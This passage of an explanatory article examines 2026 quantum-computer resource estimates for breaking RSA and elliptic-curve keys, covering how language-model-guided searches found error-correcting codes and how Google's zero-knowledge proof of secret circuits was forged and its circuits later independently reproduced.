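In the smallest machine, each Toffoli gate takes about 960 error-correction cycles, or roughly a second, so 90 million gates take about 1,000 days. *Expert commentary what do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026), from the Delft research institute QuTech, also gives almost three years. The design for RSA-2048 has a larger memory and 11,033 atoms, because Gidney's computation needs about 1,400 logical qubits and the 10,000-atom machine's memory holds only 1,224. QuTech gives a running time of 100 years for RSA-2048 and Physics World gives 120, but both mistakenly describe the computation as running on the 10,000-atom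 machine.

The smallest machine is slow because its processor holds only 10 logical qubits, so it spends much of its time moving data in and out of the memory. The balanced design's processor holds 148 logical qubits. This design needs about 2,200 more atoms in total and runs the elliptic-curve computation nearly four times as fast. Both designs run their gates one at a time.

The time-efficient designs run many gates at once, up to 130 for ECC-256 and 1,160 for RSA-2048, directly on the blocks that hold the data, which avoids most of the transfers. For RSA, Cain and colleagues also went back to Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 computation, which has fewer than half as many gates as Gidney's newer one but needs more than four times as many logical qubits. The extra qubits are one reason the machine grows to 102,000 atoms.

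For ECC-256, the fastest design uses about twice as many atoms as the balanced one and cuts the time per key by a factor of 26, from 264 days to about ten. With the balanced design, an attacker could break only one or two keys a year and would have to choose targets very carefully. The fastest design would raise that to about 36 keys a year.

Comparing the total effort in qubit-days shows which designs are more efficient. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues estimated that 19 million atoms protected by surface codes could break an RSA-2048 key in about a week, also with a one-millisecond cycle. That is about 133 million qubit-days. Oratomic's balanced design would use 13,255 atoms for 27 years, which is almost exactly the same total, so it needs far fewer atoms only because it runs far longer. The time-efficient design would need only about 10 million qubit-days, which would make it more efficient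 as well as smaller, but it has the least evidence behind it.

### Simulated, extrapolated and assumed

Cain and colleagues used ordinary computers to simulate how well their codes protect data. They added random errors to every operation, simulated storing data through up to 12 cycles of checks, and counted how often their decoder failed to recover it. They also simulated an operation on one of the small blocks, which holds 10 logical qubits. The operation failed more often than an idle block did, but less than ten times as often. The researchers expect the larger blocks to behave similarly, but left those simulations for later.

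The failure rates that matter are too low to simulate directly, because a simulation would have to run for billions of cycles to produce one failure. The team instead simulated more error-prone qubits, for which failures are common, and extended the trend to better ones. At the usual physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, the extrapolation gives up to one failure in 10 billion cycles for the smaller memory and about one in 100 billion for the larger.

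How fast failures become rarer depends on the code's distance. Nobody has calculated the exact distances of these codes, but Cain and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of errors and found upper limits of 20 and 24. If the true distances are smaller, the memory would fail more often than the extrapolation suggests. However, failures dropped faster in the simulations than theory allows in the long run, and the team used the slower theoretical rate.

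The headline numbers don't show how low the physical error rate must be. The 264-day computation runs through about 23 billion cycles. At one failure per 10 billion cycles, it would fail about twice on average, and about one run in ten would finish without an error. To succeed nine times out of ten, the 11,961-atom machine needs a physical error rate of 0.07 per cent, which is lower than the 0.1 per cent that Google and Gidney assume. The smallest machine runs almost four times as long, so it would need a slightly lower rate still. A machine with the larger memory has 13,255 atoms and needs 0.093 per cent, close to the usual assumption.

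All of the running times assume that one cycle takes a millisecond. Cain and colleagues acknowledge that a recent experiment with far fewer atoms took several milliseconds per cycle, though its designers had not tried to make it fast. If the cycle took three milliseconds, the balanced design would need more than two years per elliptic-curve key instead of 264 days. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), a later estimate for the same kind of hardware, puts the time to measure an atom at 1 to 10 milliseconds if the atom has to stay in its trap and be cold enough for immediate use. Measurement alone would then take up the whole one-millisecond cycle or more. Cain and colleagues point to an experiment that detected ytterbium atoms in microseconds, so faster measurement is possible, but a complete machine would have to combine it with everything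 else the computation requires.

The elliptic-curve times depend on another guess, about the mix of operations in the computation. Google published the number of gates but withheld the circuits, so Cain and colleagues assumed a mix similar to that of earlier published designs. A different mix would change the time per gate, especially in the smallest machine, where some operations take far longer than others.

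The ten-day estimate depends on several further assumptions. The design uses codes from a paper that the team had not yet published. It also requires operations on hundreds of logical qubits at once. Researchers had worked out how to do this for related codes, but their simulations covered only about ten simultaneous measurements. Finally, the team calculated the speedup only for addition and assumed that the rest of the computation would speed up by the same factor.

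Cain and colleagues call these estimates preliminary and give a range for some of them. The estimate of 26,000 atoms could rise to 31,000 if the parallel operations need more helpers, and the estimate of 102,000 could rise to 130,000. They give no range for the running times. So the claim that somewhat more than 10,000 atoms could hold the computation has much better support than the claim that a machine could finish it in ten days.

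The Oratomic paper also suggests that much faster machines are possible. Better codes and circuits might shorten the time by another factor of ten. With faster measurement and atoms that travel at constant speed instead of stopping and starting, runs could take hours or even minutes. The paper says this would require further invention, and the figures in the table don't include any of these improvements.

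### Jeff Thompson's objection

Jeff Thompson, the Princeton physicist who welcomed Google's reduction, was more sceptical of Oratomic's. He told Ostrovsky that many of the assumptions were "untested" and that it is "very easy" to make the computer smaller "if you just assume better qubits".

Thompson's neutral-atom company, Logiqal, competes with Oratomic for investors and staff, so he has a reason to play down Oratomic's results. But he has no reason to dismiss neutral atoms in general, and he knows the hardware well. Cain and colleagues cite his research in their paper.

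Most of the reduction in size comes from the codes, and only a small part from the better qubits he mentioned. With the larger memory, the design works at almost the same error rate that other researchers assume and still needs only 13,255 atoms. The word "untested" applies much more to the running times, because nobody has demonstrated a one-millisecond cycle on a machine of this size or run a hundred gates in parallel on such codes.

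The researchers told Ostrovsky that "many open challenges" remain before anyone builds a dangerous quantum computer, and their paper also describes substantial engineering challenges. In the launch announcement, Bluvstein called a fault-tolerant machine by the end of the decade "plausible, although not guaranteed."

### What experimenters had shown by March 2026

Experimenters had demonstrated most of the required capabilities separately. Endres's group had trapped 6,100 atoms that kept their quantum states well, but had not computed with them. Other experiments had run fault-tolerant operations on up to about 500 atoms, with error rates about half the error-correction threshold. *Trapping of Single Atoms in Metasurface Optical Tweezer Arrays* (2024) describes a metasurface, a flat plate whose tiny structures split one laser beam into many. The metasurface produced 360,000 traps, though the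 researchers caught atoms only in smaller arrays.

Making atoms interact accurately takes intense laser light, and experimenters had done this only across regions of a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues note that the laser does useful work only about 0.1 per cent of the time, and they propose sweeping the beam across the array to reach many more atoms. They think all these techniques are compatible, but nobody had combined them at close to the required scale.

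A code-breaking machine would also have to run without interruption for days or years, replacing lost atoms as it went. Chiu and colleagues operated a 3,000-atom system continuously in 2025, which suggests that replacing atoms during a run can work.

### Progress since then

In June, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing trapped more atoms than Oratomic's smallest design needs. They used a plate two centimetres across to make 18,225 traps and caught an average of 11,022 atoms. With two lasers of twice the power, they expect to trap three to four times as many, which would exceed the 26,000 in Oratomic's ten-day design. Their paper, *Trapping 11,000 Atoms in a Tweezer Array Generated by a Single Metasurface* (2026), appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in November.

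The atoms landed at random and filled about 60 per cent of the traps. A computer needs an atom in every position its code uses, so the next step is to move atoms into the gaps. The group performed no quantum operations. To photograph the array, they lit it for 200 milliseconds, which is 200 times as long as an error-correction cycle in the Oratomic design. An exposure that long is fine for counting atoms, but it shows how far a large trapped array still is from a working processor.

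Atom Computing, a Colorado company, made progress on error correction in the same month. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reports that the company's logical error rate fell as it added physical qubits, which should happen below the threshold and is necessary for a large machine. Cain and colleagues had already cited an earlier neutral-atom experiment that worked below the threshold, so the new result is mainly a confirmation by another group. A week later, Atom Computing (2026) said it had raised more than $300 million, including a planned $100 million from the US Department of Commerce.

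Oratomic's announcements since March have mostly been about fundraising. It raised $300 million in July to expand hardware fabrication, algorithm research and its engineering teams, according to The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Raises $300 Million Series A*. Three months later it raised another $475 million, which increased its valuation from $1.5 billion to $5.5 billion, according to Dotson (2026) in *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+*.

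Bluvstein said in July that researchers had verified all the core components on somewhat smaller systems, according to 中财网's *仅需2万量子比特！Oratomic获3亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Oratomic plans to skip the small, error-prone machines that other firms sell and go straight to a fault-tolerant one. That saves effort on products with little use, but outsiders may have few intermediate results to judge its progress by.

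### Google's neutral-atom programme

Google announced its neutral-atom programme a week before the Oratomic paper appeared and hired Adam Kaufman, a physicist at the JILA research institute on the University of Colorado's campus, to lead the experiments. The University of Colorado's *Google Quantum AI Engages JILA Fellow Adam Kaufman* (2026) calls the programme the company's first large-scale investment in the technology, although Google had invested in QuEra, a maker of neutral-atom computers, in 2024.

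Neven lists error correction adapted to movable atoms as part of the programme, to save both qubits and time. Google's researchers will also simulate possible designs on the company's ordinary computers and build hardware. Their target for superconducting chips is tens of thousands of qubits, and their target for atoms is long computations with many cycles, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Google Quantum AI adopts dual modality strategy with neutral atom expansion*. Each target addresses the main weakness of its hardware, since chips have few qubits and atoms are slow.

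The timing led to speculation that Google was reacting to Oratomic. Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that his team was seeing its research affect the wider industry. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had been assessing atomic quantum computing for "multiple years". Both may be true, and public information doesn't show how much Oratomic's research influenced the decision. Google does not appear to have published an experiment from the new programme yet.

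### Later estimates

In April, researchers continued the search for denser codes with *Towards Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Error Correction with Reconfigurable Atom Arrays*, which cites the Oratomic paper. Cain and colleagues had predicted that better codes could halve the number of atoms in their smallest machine, but that much larger reductions would require smaller computations or more accurate atoms.

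In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* proposed dividing the work among six processors and a memory, which exchange quantum information using light or by physically moving atoms. The system has about half a million atoms, five times as many as Oratomic's 97-day design for the same key. But no single array has to hold them all, so the system may be easier to build than one very large machine.

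The closest comparison for ECC-256 is IonQ's 26-day design for trapped ions, published in September. *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* puts its size at 19,397 physical qubits. Its running time falls between those of Oratomic's two faster designs, and its size is close to that of the smaller one. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, says it worked out the computation down to the basic steps of error correction. Cain and colleagues did not attempt this for their time-efficient designs, so the similar sizes make a machine of about 20,000 qubits more believable but do not confirm that Oratomic's version would run as fast as they project.

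## How AI contributed to the Oratomic design and to later work

A week after the Oratomic paper appeared, its authors told TIME that AI had been "instrumental" in the research. Dolev Bluvstein said there was "no question" that the team had used it to work faster. Robert Huang, whom the paper lists as Hsin-Yuan Huang, said the team's key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse", too badly for the design to work. Huang then tried OpenEvolve, a free tool in which language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude repeatedly rewrite a program while a scoring routine keeps the best versions.

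He didn't expect the models to find anything useful. They tried thousands of ideas, drew on narrow specialities within quantum computing, and combined earlier results in what he called a "novel way". The team spent months checking the output before it was confident enough to share it.

Huang believes that without AI he and his colleagues would have tried a few ideas, seen them fail and decided that the project was impossible. John Preskill was surprised by how far the number of qubits fell, but said that humans still drove the research by asking the right questions and steering the AI towards useful answers. Both can be right, since somebody had to choose the problem and decide what counted as a good solution before a search could begin.

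Ostrovsky didn't report what was 1,000 times worse. It was more likely the memory's failure rate than the number of atoms, which can probably be ruled out because 1,000 times Oratomic's total would be about 10 million, far more than Google needs with ordinary surface codes. At the usual physical error rate, Oratomic's memory would fail up to about once in 10 billion cycles, or roughly twice during the 264-day computation. A memory 1,000 times worse could fail about 2,000 times, which fits Huang's remark that the whole thing "would not work".

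### One phrase in an appendix

Ostrovsky wrote that the draft paper did not mention AI's part in its key results. This is nearly right, but in an appendix on codes, Cain and colleagues state that four of the codes are new and came from an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search". For details they refer to a companion paper by Caltech and Oratomic, *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*, then in preparation.

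The paper credits AI only with finding the four error-correcting codes used for the three versions of the memory and the larger of the two processors. In the smallest design, the memory takes up about three-fifths of the atoms, and the small processor uses a code that other researchers had already published. The computations for breaking keys came from Google and from Gidney. TIME called the AI's product an algorithm, but the paper doesn't credit AI with any change to Shor's algorithm.

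Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that the team would publish a follow-up on its use of AI. This is presumably the companion paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Its absence matters beyond the history of the discovery because the fastest Oratomic designs, including the one that would break an elliptic-curve key in ten days, use codes from that paper.

For now, the claim that AI was essential rests on interviews with people who own shares in the company. They have not published the failed early versions, the prompts, or a comparison with a search that used no language model. The codes are easier to trust because Cain and colleagues published the complete specification of each one, so other researchers can test them without knowing how they were found.

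The team had considered which of its methods it could responsibly publish, but Ostrovsky didn't report whether that was why AI got so little space.

Google did not accept that Oratomic had led the way. Huang worked at Google Quantum AI before he left in 2026 to co-found Oratomic, and he had told a friend there that he was "seeing lots of crazy results" with AI. A few months later, in early March, Google advertised for a quantum researcher to build AI-based "discovery pipelines". A Google spokesperson replied that the company had published research on AI for quantum error correction "for years", and that some "newer entrants" were now pursuing similar ideas. Google does have this record, but much of it concerns neural networks that serve as decoders, which is a different task from using a language model to invent the code itself. Google also has some claim to priority in that second task,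 because Huang's tool imitates a Google system.

### Proposing, scoring and keeping the best

OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of Google's AlphaEvolve. Asankhaya Sharma released it in 2025, according to the references in *CVEvolve* (2026). In *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, another team adapted it to look for new quantum algorithms.

To start a search, a researcher writes a simple program that produces candidate solutions, a checker that scores them, and a description of the problem. The language model receives one of the better programs found so far and its scores, then proposes a change. The computer runs the changed program, scores the output with the checker, and saves the program to an archive if the score is high enough. The next round draws on the archive. Many versions of this method keep separate populations of programs so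 that one early success doesn't displace every other approach.

The language model does not have to be reliable, because the checker gives nonsensical proposals a low score and the search moves on. The model also does not need retraining. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) describes a search of this kind for codes that protect ordinary data, in which the model's parameters stay fixed throughout and progress accumulates in the archive.

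Error-correcting codes suit this method because a short description can define a very large code. Oratomic's main memory code has 4,350 data atoms, but a table of 21 whole numbers between 0 and 74 defines it completely. There are about 10<sup>39</sup> such tables, far too many to try even though many give equivalent codes. The construction guarantees that each table gives a valid code, but most of these codes are poor. Ordinary optimisation methods do badly here because they need the quality of the code to change smoothly as the numbers change, and with whole numbers it doesn't.

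A computer can also score candidates quickly. In *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, checking a code exactly took seconds, while the model took minutes to write a proposal, so it made sense for each proposed program to try many codes.

Evolving programs instead of single codes also means that one change can improve a whole family of codes. A program can contain a general rule, for example that one number in the recipe should always be a third of some dimension of the code, and apply it to codes of many sizes.

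### IBM's 465 codes, and distances that were too high

The best-documented search with Huang's tool comes from IBM. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for codes in the high-rate family that IBM plans to use in its machines. They ran about 1,650 rounds, screened about 200,000 candidates and found 465 distinct codes with up to 360 data qubits. The project took about 140 hours of computing and cost about $400 in model fees. They knew of Oratomic's earlier search, but its details were unpublished, so they thought theirs might be the first full account of this method for quantum codes.

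IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* compares the process to panning for gold. Quick tests remove most of the candidate codes, and a slow, exact test examines the rest. The quickest test takes about two seconds and only counts logical qubits. Later tests estimate the code's distance, which measures how well it resists errors.

Most of the 465 codes do not improve on what IBM already had. IBM's standard code, the "gross code", stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits with a distance of 12. The search found a new type of code that matches these figures, but no code of that size that beats them. One code with 24 logical qubits and the same distance turned out to be two gross codes side by side. A more useful one stores 16 logical qubits in 288 data qubits, also with a distance of 12. Another stores 50 logical qubits but has a distance of only 8. IBM Research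 cautions that much more work is needed to determine whether the codes are useful in practice.

The checking of code distances is the most valuable part of the paper. Computing a code's distance exactly is hard, so researchers usually run a program that looks for damaging combinations of errors and reports the smallest it finds. If the program misses a smaller one, the code appears better than it is. An evolutionary search makes this problem worse because it favours codes whose distances are overestimated.

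This happened to IBM early on, when its search converged on codes whose recipes repeated the same half twice. They seemed to store many logical qubits, and the quick test still put the distance of one at up to 14 after 1.5 million attempts. An exact solver showed in less than a second that the true distance was 2, so the code could not correct even one error. Across the catalogue, the quick test overestimated distances by a factor of up to 12, mainly for codes that store many logical qubits in few physical ones. Cruz-Benito and colleagues ran the exact solver on all their codes, although for some it could only find an upper limit in the time available.

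Oratomic's codes are of that dense kind, and Cain and colleagues estimated their distances with the same sort of quick test, using at least 25,000 attempts for each of the two types of error. IBM's experience is a good reason to treat the distances of 20 and 24 as upper limits only, but not to dismiss the Oratomic memory. Cain and colleagues also simulated how often the memory fails, which would almost certainly have revealed a distance as low as 2, but might not have revealed a distance of 16 instead of 20 because the lowest failure rates are extrapolations.

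### Whether the language model makes a difference

A computer that tries thousands of codes will find some good ones even if it chooses them at random, so judging Huang's claim would require running the same search with and without a language model. Oratomic hasn't published such a test, but Liu and Marquardt (2026), two physicists at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, have. In *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, first posted in June and revised in November, they searched the lifted-product family, which includes Oratomic's memory codes.

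In each of 500 rounds, the model rewrote a program, which then produced 60 candidate codes. The instructions specified a change to the rule for filling in the recipe's table, the shape of the table, or the underlying algebraic structure. A two-second test picked the five most promising candidates for a longer test. The archive kept the best programs for each of ten density ranges, so that the search didn't neglect either sparse or dense codes.

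Liu and Marquardt then replaced the language model with random changes and with hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help. With the same number of rounds, their best language model beat all of these runs. This is the clearest published evidence that the model contributes something beyond computing power. It supports Huang's account only indirectly, because the codes in this search had fewer than 600 data qubits and Oratomic's memory has thousands.

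Their best code stores 121 logical qubits in 585 data qubits with a distance of 24. A common way to rate codes is to multiply the number of logical qubits by the square of the distance and divide by the number of data qubits. A surface code scores 1, the gross code 12 and this one 119. Oratomic's main memory code scores at most 113, although it is more than seven times as large and large codes can reach higher scores. This comparison slightly overstates the new code's advantage. Each of its checks involves 12 qubits, compared with 10 in Oratomic's code and 6 in the gross code, and larger checks are harder to carry out accurately. Its ratio of logical to data qubits is also lower, at 21 per cent compared with 28 for Oratomic's memory code.

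This distance is exact, unlike Oratomic's. Liu and Marquardt certified the distances of all their leading codes except the two sparsest, for which the calculation was infeasible. They acknowledge that other recent constructions outside the family they searched score higher at several densities.

Human experts with a fast enough checker can still compete with AI. In July, six of the Oratomic paper's nine authors and three Caltech colleagues presented a family they call mitten codes. *High-rate qLDPC processors* (Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that used theorems to rule out unpromising recipes and then tried the rest by brute force. The team could do this because they had written a program that estimates distances up to 800,000 times faster than existing tools. One of the resulting codes has 630 data qubits and an estimated distance of up to 20. Liu and Marquardt later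 found a code with the same density and a certified distance of 20 that uses 585 data qubits, 7 per cent fewer.

The language model had a clear advantage over blind search but only a small one over experts with a good tool. People might therefore have found the codes without AI, though Huang may well be right that his own team would have given up in 2025 or early 2026.

Mitten codes also address a weakness in the March paper. They come in small blocks, which are easier to simulate, so Bhardwaj and colleagues could estimate without extrapolating from noisier qubits that a 300-qubit block would fail about once in 100 billion cycles. They also simulated 15 billion operations on a larger block and saw two failures.

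### From good scores to working circuits

A high score doesn't guarantee that a code will perform well on a real machine. Liu and Marquardt ran a second search that scored codes by their simulated failure rate. One of the codes it found had a distance of 12 and failed less often than their record code with a distance of 24. Carrying out the checks introduces errors, so a code with simpler checks can fail less often at realistic error rates, even if its distance is shorter.

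*OmniQEC* (Yan, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a paper led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a search built around this problem. A fast loop generates codes and ranks them by estimated properties, which takes seconds per code. A slow loop works out a full sequence of operations for the most promising codes and simulates it with noise, which takes minutes to hours. Both loops send their results back to the language model. Yan and colleagues ran the system with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on four families of codes and 14 sizes of machine.

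In simulations of a machine with 98 qubits in total, Yan and colleagues' codes outperformed a standard IBM code with 72 data qubits, and on a machine with 240 they outperformed the gross code. Yan and colleagues measured failures per logical qubit, so a code can do better on this measure while storing fewer logical qubits. When they removed the feedback from the slow loop, the results became more erratic and the search sometimes drifted towards codes that looked good but performed badly. They only estimated or bounded the codes' distances, so their evidence is the simulated failure rates, which held up at error rates other than the one used in the search.

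A quantum computer must also compute with its logical qubits, and each operation needs a circuit that doesn't let one fault spread into many. Physicists have mostly designed such circuits by hand. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, November 2026) describes using a language model to design them. The model writes a short program that builds a circuit, and can test circuits with a verifier before submitting one. It found fault-tolerant circuits for every task it was given, including preparing logical qubits, operating on them and moving data from one code to another.

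Their verifier tries every combination of faults that the code is supposed to withstand, instead of a random sample. This is the most thorough check described here, but it quickly becomes impractical as the code's distance grows. A code with a distance of 3 has to withstand only one fault, so the verifier can try each possible fault in turn. At a distance of 20, the verifier would have to try every combination of up to nine faults among thousands of possible places. A similar obstacle led Oratomic's team to compute on small blocks.

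Researchers have also begun to use language models as everyday assistants. In *Quantum LDPC codes with design rate 1/5 and good performance*, released jointly with the paper on mitten codes, Hong (2026) acknowledges AI help with simulations, brainstorming and checking proofs. *High-rate low-distance color codes* (2026) reports using Claude to find some of its codes and to draft parts of the proofs. Both disclosures are one sentence long, like Oratomic's, but neither suggests that the project would have failed without AI.

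### Building the machine

All of these searches depend on a checker that can score thousands of attempts with little computation. Physicists have no comparable checker for hardware. To find out whether a new way of moving atoms works, they have to buy lasers, align them and run the experiment, because simulations can't yet predict every problem.

AI helps operate existing quantum computers. QuEra, a neutral-atom company, reports in *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* that an AI agent can bring lasers back to the right frequency in seconds and has tuned them to a fifth of their previous noise. This task resembles the code searches because the agent can try a setting and immediately measure the result. Using the agent saves technicians' time.

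Codes can improve faster than the equipment that moves the atoms. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated that moving atoms for their mitten codes would take 5 to 15 milliseconds per cycle with four of the devices that steer the laser beams, and 9 to 23 milliseconds with two. Oratomic assumed one millisecond per cycle when it estimated running times in March.

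## Google's decision to withhold its circuits, and what came of it

Babbush and colleagues published the number of qubits and gates their attack would need, but not the circuits, the exact sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the circuits exist without seeing them. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he mentioned one precedent from the 1500s, when mathematicians challenged their rivals to contests to show that they could solve quartic equations.

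### Why Google kept the circuits secret

Google's researchers had previously published such work in full, including Gidney's designs for breaking RSA-2048. This time Babbush and colleagues argued that attackers and defenders need different information. A bank deciding when to replace its keys has to know how large a machine the attack requires, because if it overestimates the size, it may think it can safely wait. It doesn't need the circuits for that, but a thief with a quantum computer would need them to steal anything.

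The team took its model from software security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details later, so that users have time to install a fix. Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for such flaws, sets strict disclosure deadlines. The embargo normally lasts a few months, but it can last longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards, which are harder to fix. Babbush and colleagues put elliptic-curve cryptography in this category and concluded that they could withhold the circuits and still follow accepted practice.

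The comparison with a software embargo is incomplete, because an embargo ends with publication but Google's argument for withholding the circuits included no end date. Google's deadline for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for almost three years to protect even Google.

The team had a reason to prove its figures and not just state them, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. A false report that someone could soon break its keys might do damage, and Babbush and colleagues wrote that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an attack. They also declared that some of them owned cryptocurrency, and that none had bets on any cryptocurrency falling in price when the paper first appeared.

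Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to adopt the same method, and events over the next two months tested that proposal.

### What the zero-knowledge proof shows

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs the total. If the total is 5, the proof convinces everyone that somebody ran the program correctly and got 5, without revealing whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

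In Google's case, the secret input is a circuit and the program is a checker. The checker simulates the circuit, compares its answers with the correct ones, and counts its qubits and gates. If an answer is wrong or a count is over the limit, the checker stops with an error and produces no proof. An ordinary computer can run the simulation because the circuit does ordinary arithmetic. A quantum computer gets its advantage from running the same circuit on a vast number of inputs at once.

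Each circuit adds two points on the curve secp256k1. Point addition is the most resource-intensive step in Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves. Google proved that it had one circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Both gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

Google could not choose test inputs that a faulty circuit happened to get right, because the checker generates them from the circuit's description. Any change to the circuit produces different test inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have at most a 0.99<sup>9024</sup> chance of passing all 9,024 tests, or about one in 2<sup>130</sup>. Smaller error rates don't matter much, because a circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would spoil at most one attack in a hundred.

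These figures are lower than the ones in Google's abstract because they cover only one addition. Breaking a key takes 28 additions, each with about 200,000 gates of overhead. The complete computation also needs 16 more logical qubits. In total, the smaller circuit needs about 81 million gates and 1,191 logical qubits, which Google rounded up to 90 million and 1,200. The other circuit needs 64 million gates and 1,441 logical qubits, which Google rounded up to 70 million and 1,450.

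The two sets of figures are easy to confuse. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved in Two Months* that about 2.6 million gates could break a key. That is too low by a factor of about 30, although the article later gives the right kind of figure, a total for the whole attack.

The proof does not cover the step from one addition to 28, but that step follows methods other researchers had already published. Google did reveal two general features of its design by stating what it had proved. Babbush and colleagues considered this harmless because recent designs shared those features anyway. They also noted that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a code-breaking quantum computer could forge it.

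### The forged proof

On 17 April, a little over two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, less than half as many total operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the proof as genuine.

No such circuit existed. Keegan Ryan, a cryptographer at the company, had found bugs in the checker. The program did not verify that the circuit description was well formed, which let Ryan make it miscount the gates. It also allowed operations that no quantum computer can perform. The zero-knowledge method worked as intended and correctly certified that the checker had approved a circuit, but the checker should have rejected that circuit.

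Ryan suspected that Google had left out some safety checks to save computing time. Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than running the program, so a check that runs millions of times adds considerable computing time.

An expert would have noticed this forgery at once, because nobody can do such a computation without Toffoli gates. But someone who wanted to frighten cryptocurrency investors could have forged a more plausible improvement, such as a gate count 20 per cent below Google's, and outsiders could not have told it from a real one. The proof was supposed to prevent that kind of false alarm.

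Google corrected the checker and issued new proofs for the same circuits. The circuits passed the corrected checker too, so Google's result evidently hadn't depended on the bugs. Trail of Bits said the scientific claim was unaffected. Babbush and colleagues thanked Ryan in the revised paper.

Trail of Bits concluded that readers of a zero-knowledge proof have to trust the people who wrote the checker, the compiler and the proof system, whereas with an ordinary paper they rely on experts who have studied the method. Few quantum physicists are qualified to judge that software. But Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the checker with good documentation. If Google had asked a few trusted reviewers to look at the circuits in private, outsiders would have had nothing to test.

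Ryan objected to treating the proof as a substitute for eventually publishing Google's circuits. Defenders also use technical details, he wrote, and the usual practice in software is to publish them about 30 days after a fix becomes available. He didn't say whether Google was right to withhold the circuits, because he couldn't judge that without seeing them.

### Schrottenloher's circuits

The secret lasted 63 days. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a cryptographer at the French research institute Inria in Rennes, published circuits of about the same size, together with the code to build and test them. He had already worked with Chevignard and Fouque on the design that used the fewest logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google and up to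 a tenth fewer gates. For the whole attack on secp256k1, calculated in the same way for both teams and before Google's rounding, the totals are:

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,462 | 58 million |

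He tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs and found them about as reliable as Google's. By his count, a more general version that doesn't rely on the special form of Bitcoin's curve would need about 106 million or 84 million gates, nearly 50% more than the version that does. These totals are useful to people who run websites, because the web's usual curve, P-256, is not the one in Google's proof.

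Schrottenloher wrote that he was following the practice of earlier papers, whose results were meant to be fully reproducible, and that his paper was not the place for a full discussion of Google's reasons for secrecy. He did not have to consider those reasons. Google could keep its own circuits secret and ask others to do the same, but it could not stop a researcher at a French public institute from publishing similar ones.

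His paper also settled most of the doubts the forgery had raised, because anyone could now check a design of nearly the same size directly.

### Gidney's verdict

Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, a post on his blog, Gidney (2026) also explained how the secrecy came about. He had found the improvement about a year earlier and intended to publish it as usual, but for the first time people objected, though he doesn't say who. He readily agreed to a zero-knowledge proof as a compromise because he had always wanted to publish one.

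Gidney took the objections seriously. He thinks the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer will exist within years is between 10 and 50 per cent, and that even 10 per cent is enough to concern anyone responsible for security. If one is built that soon, some companies, especially hardware manufacturers, may not have replaced their cryptography in time, and published circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

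Even so, he hadn't expected the circuits to stay secret through the end of the year. Circuits for different purposes share many components, and Google had described a key idea a few months earlier in a paper on another quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and saw that the idea also applied to elliptic curves. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to withhold research that seemed unrelated to code-breaking.

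Gidney would have expected the method to fail even without this clue. He thinks announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could increase the number of people working on one question a hundredfold. After Google's paper, others set up a public contest to design better circuits for the same subroutine. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that, by its own count, entries later went below both Google's and Schrottenloher's figures.

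Knowing that a solution exists also helps. Gidney mentions the mathematician George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A researcher who has seen Google's figures knows the search is worthwhile and roughly how good a result to expect.

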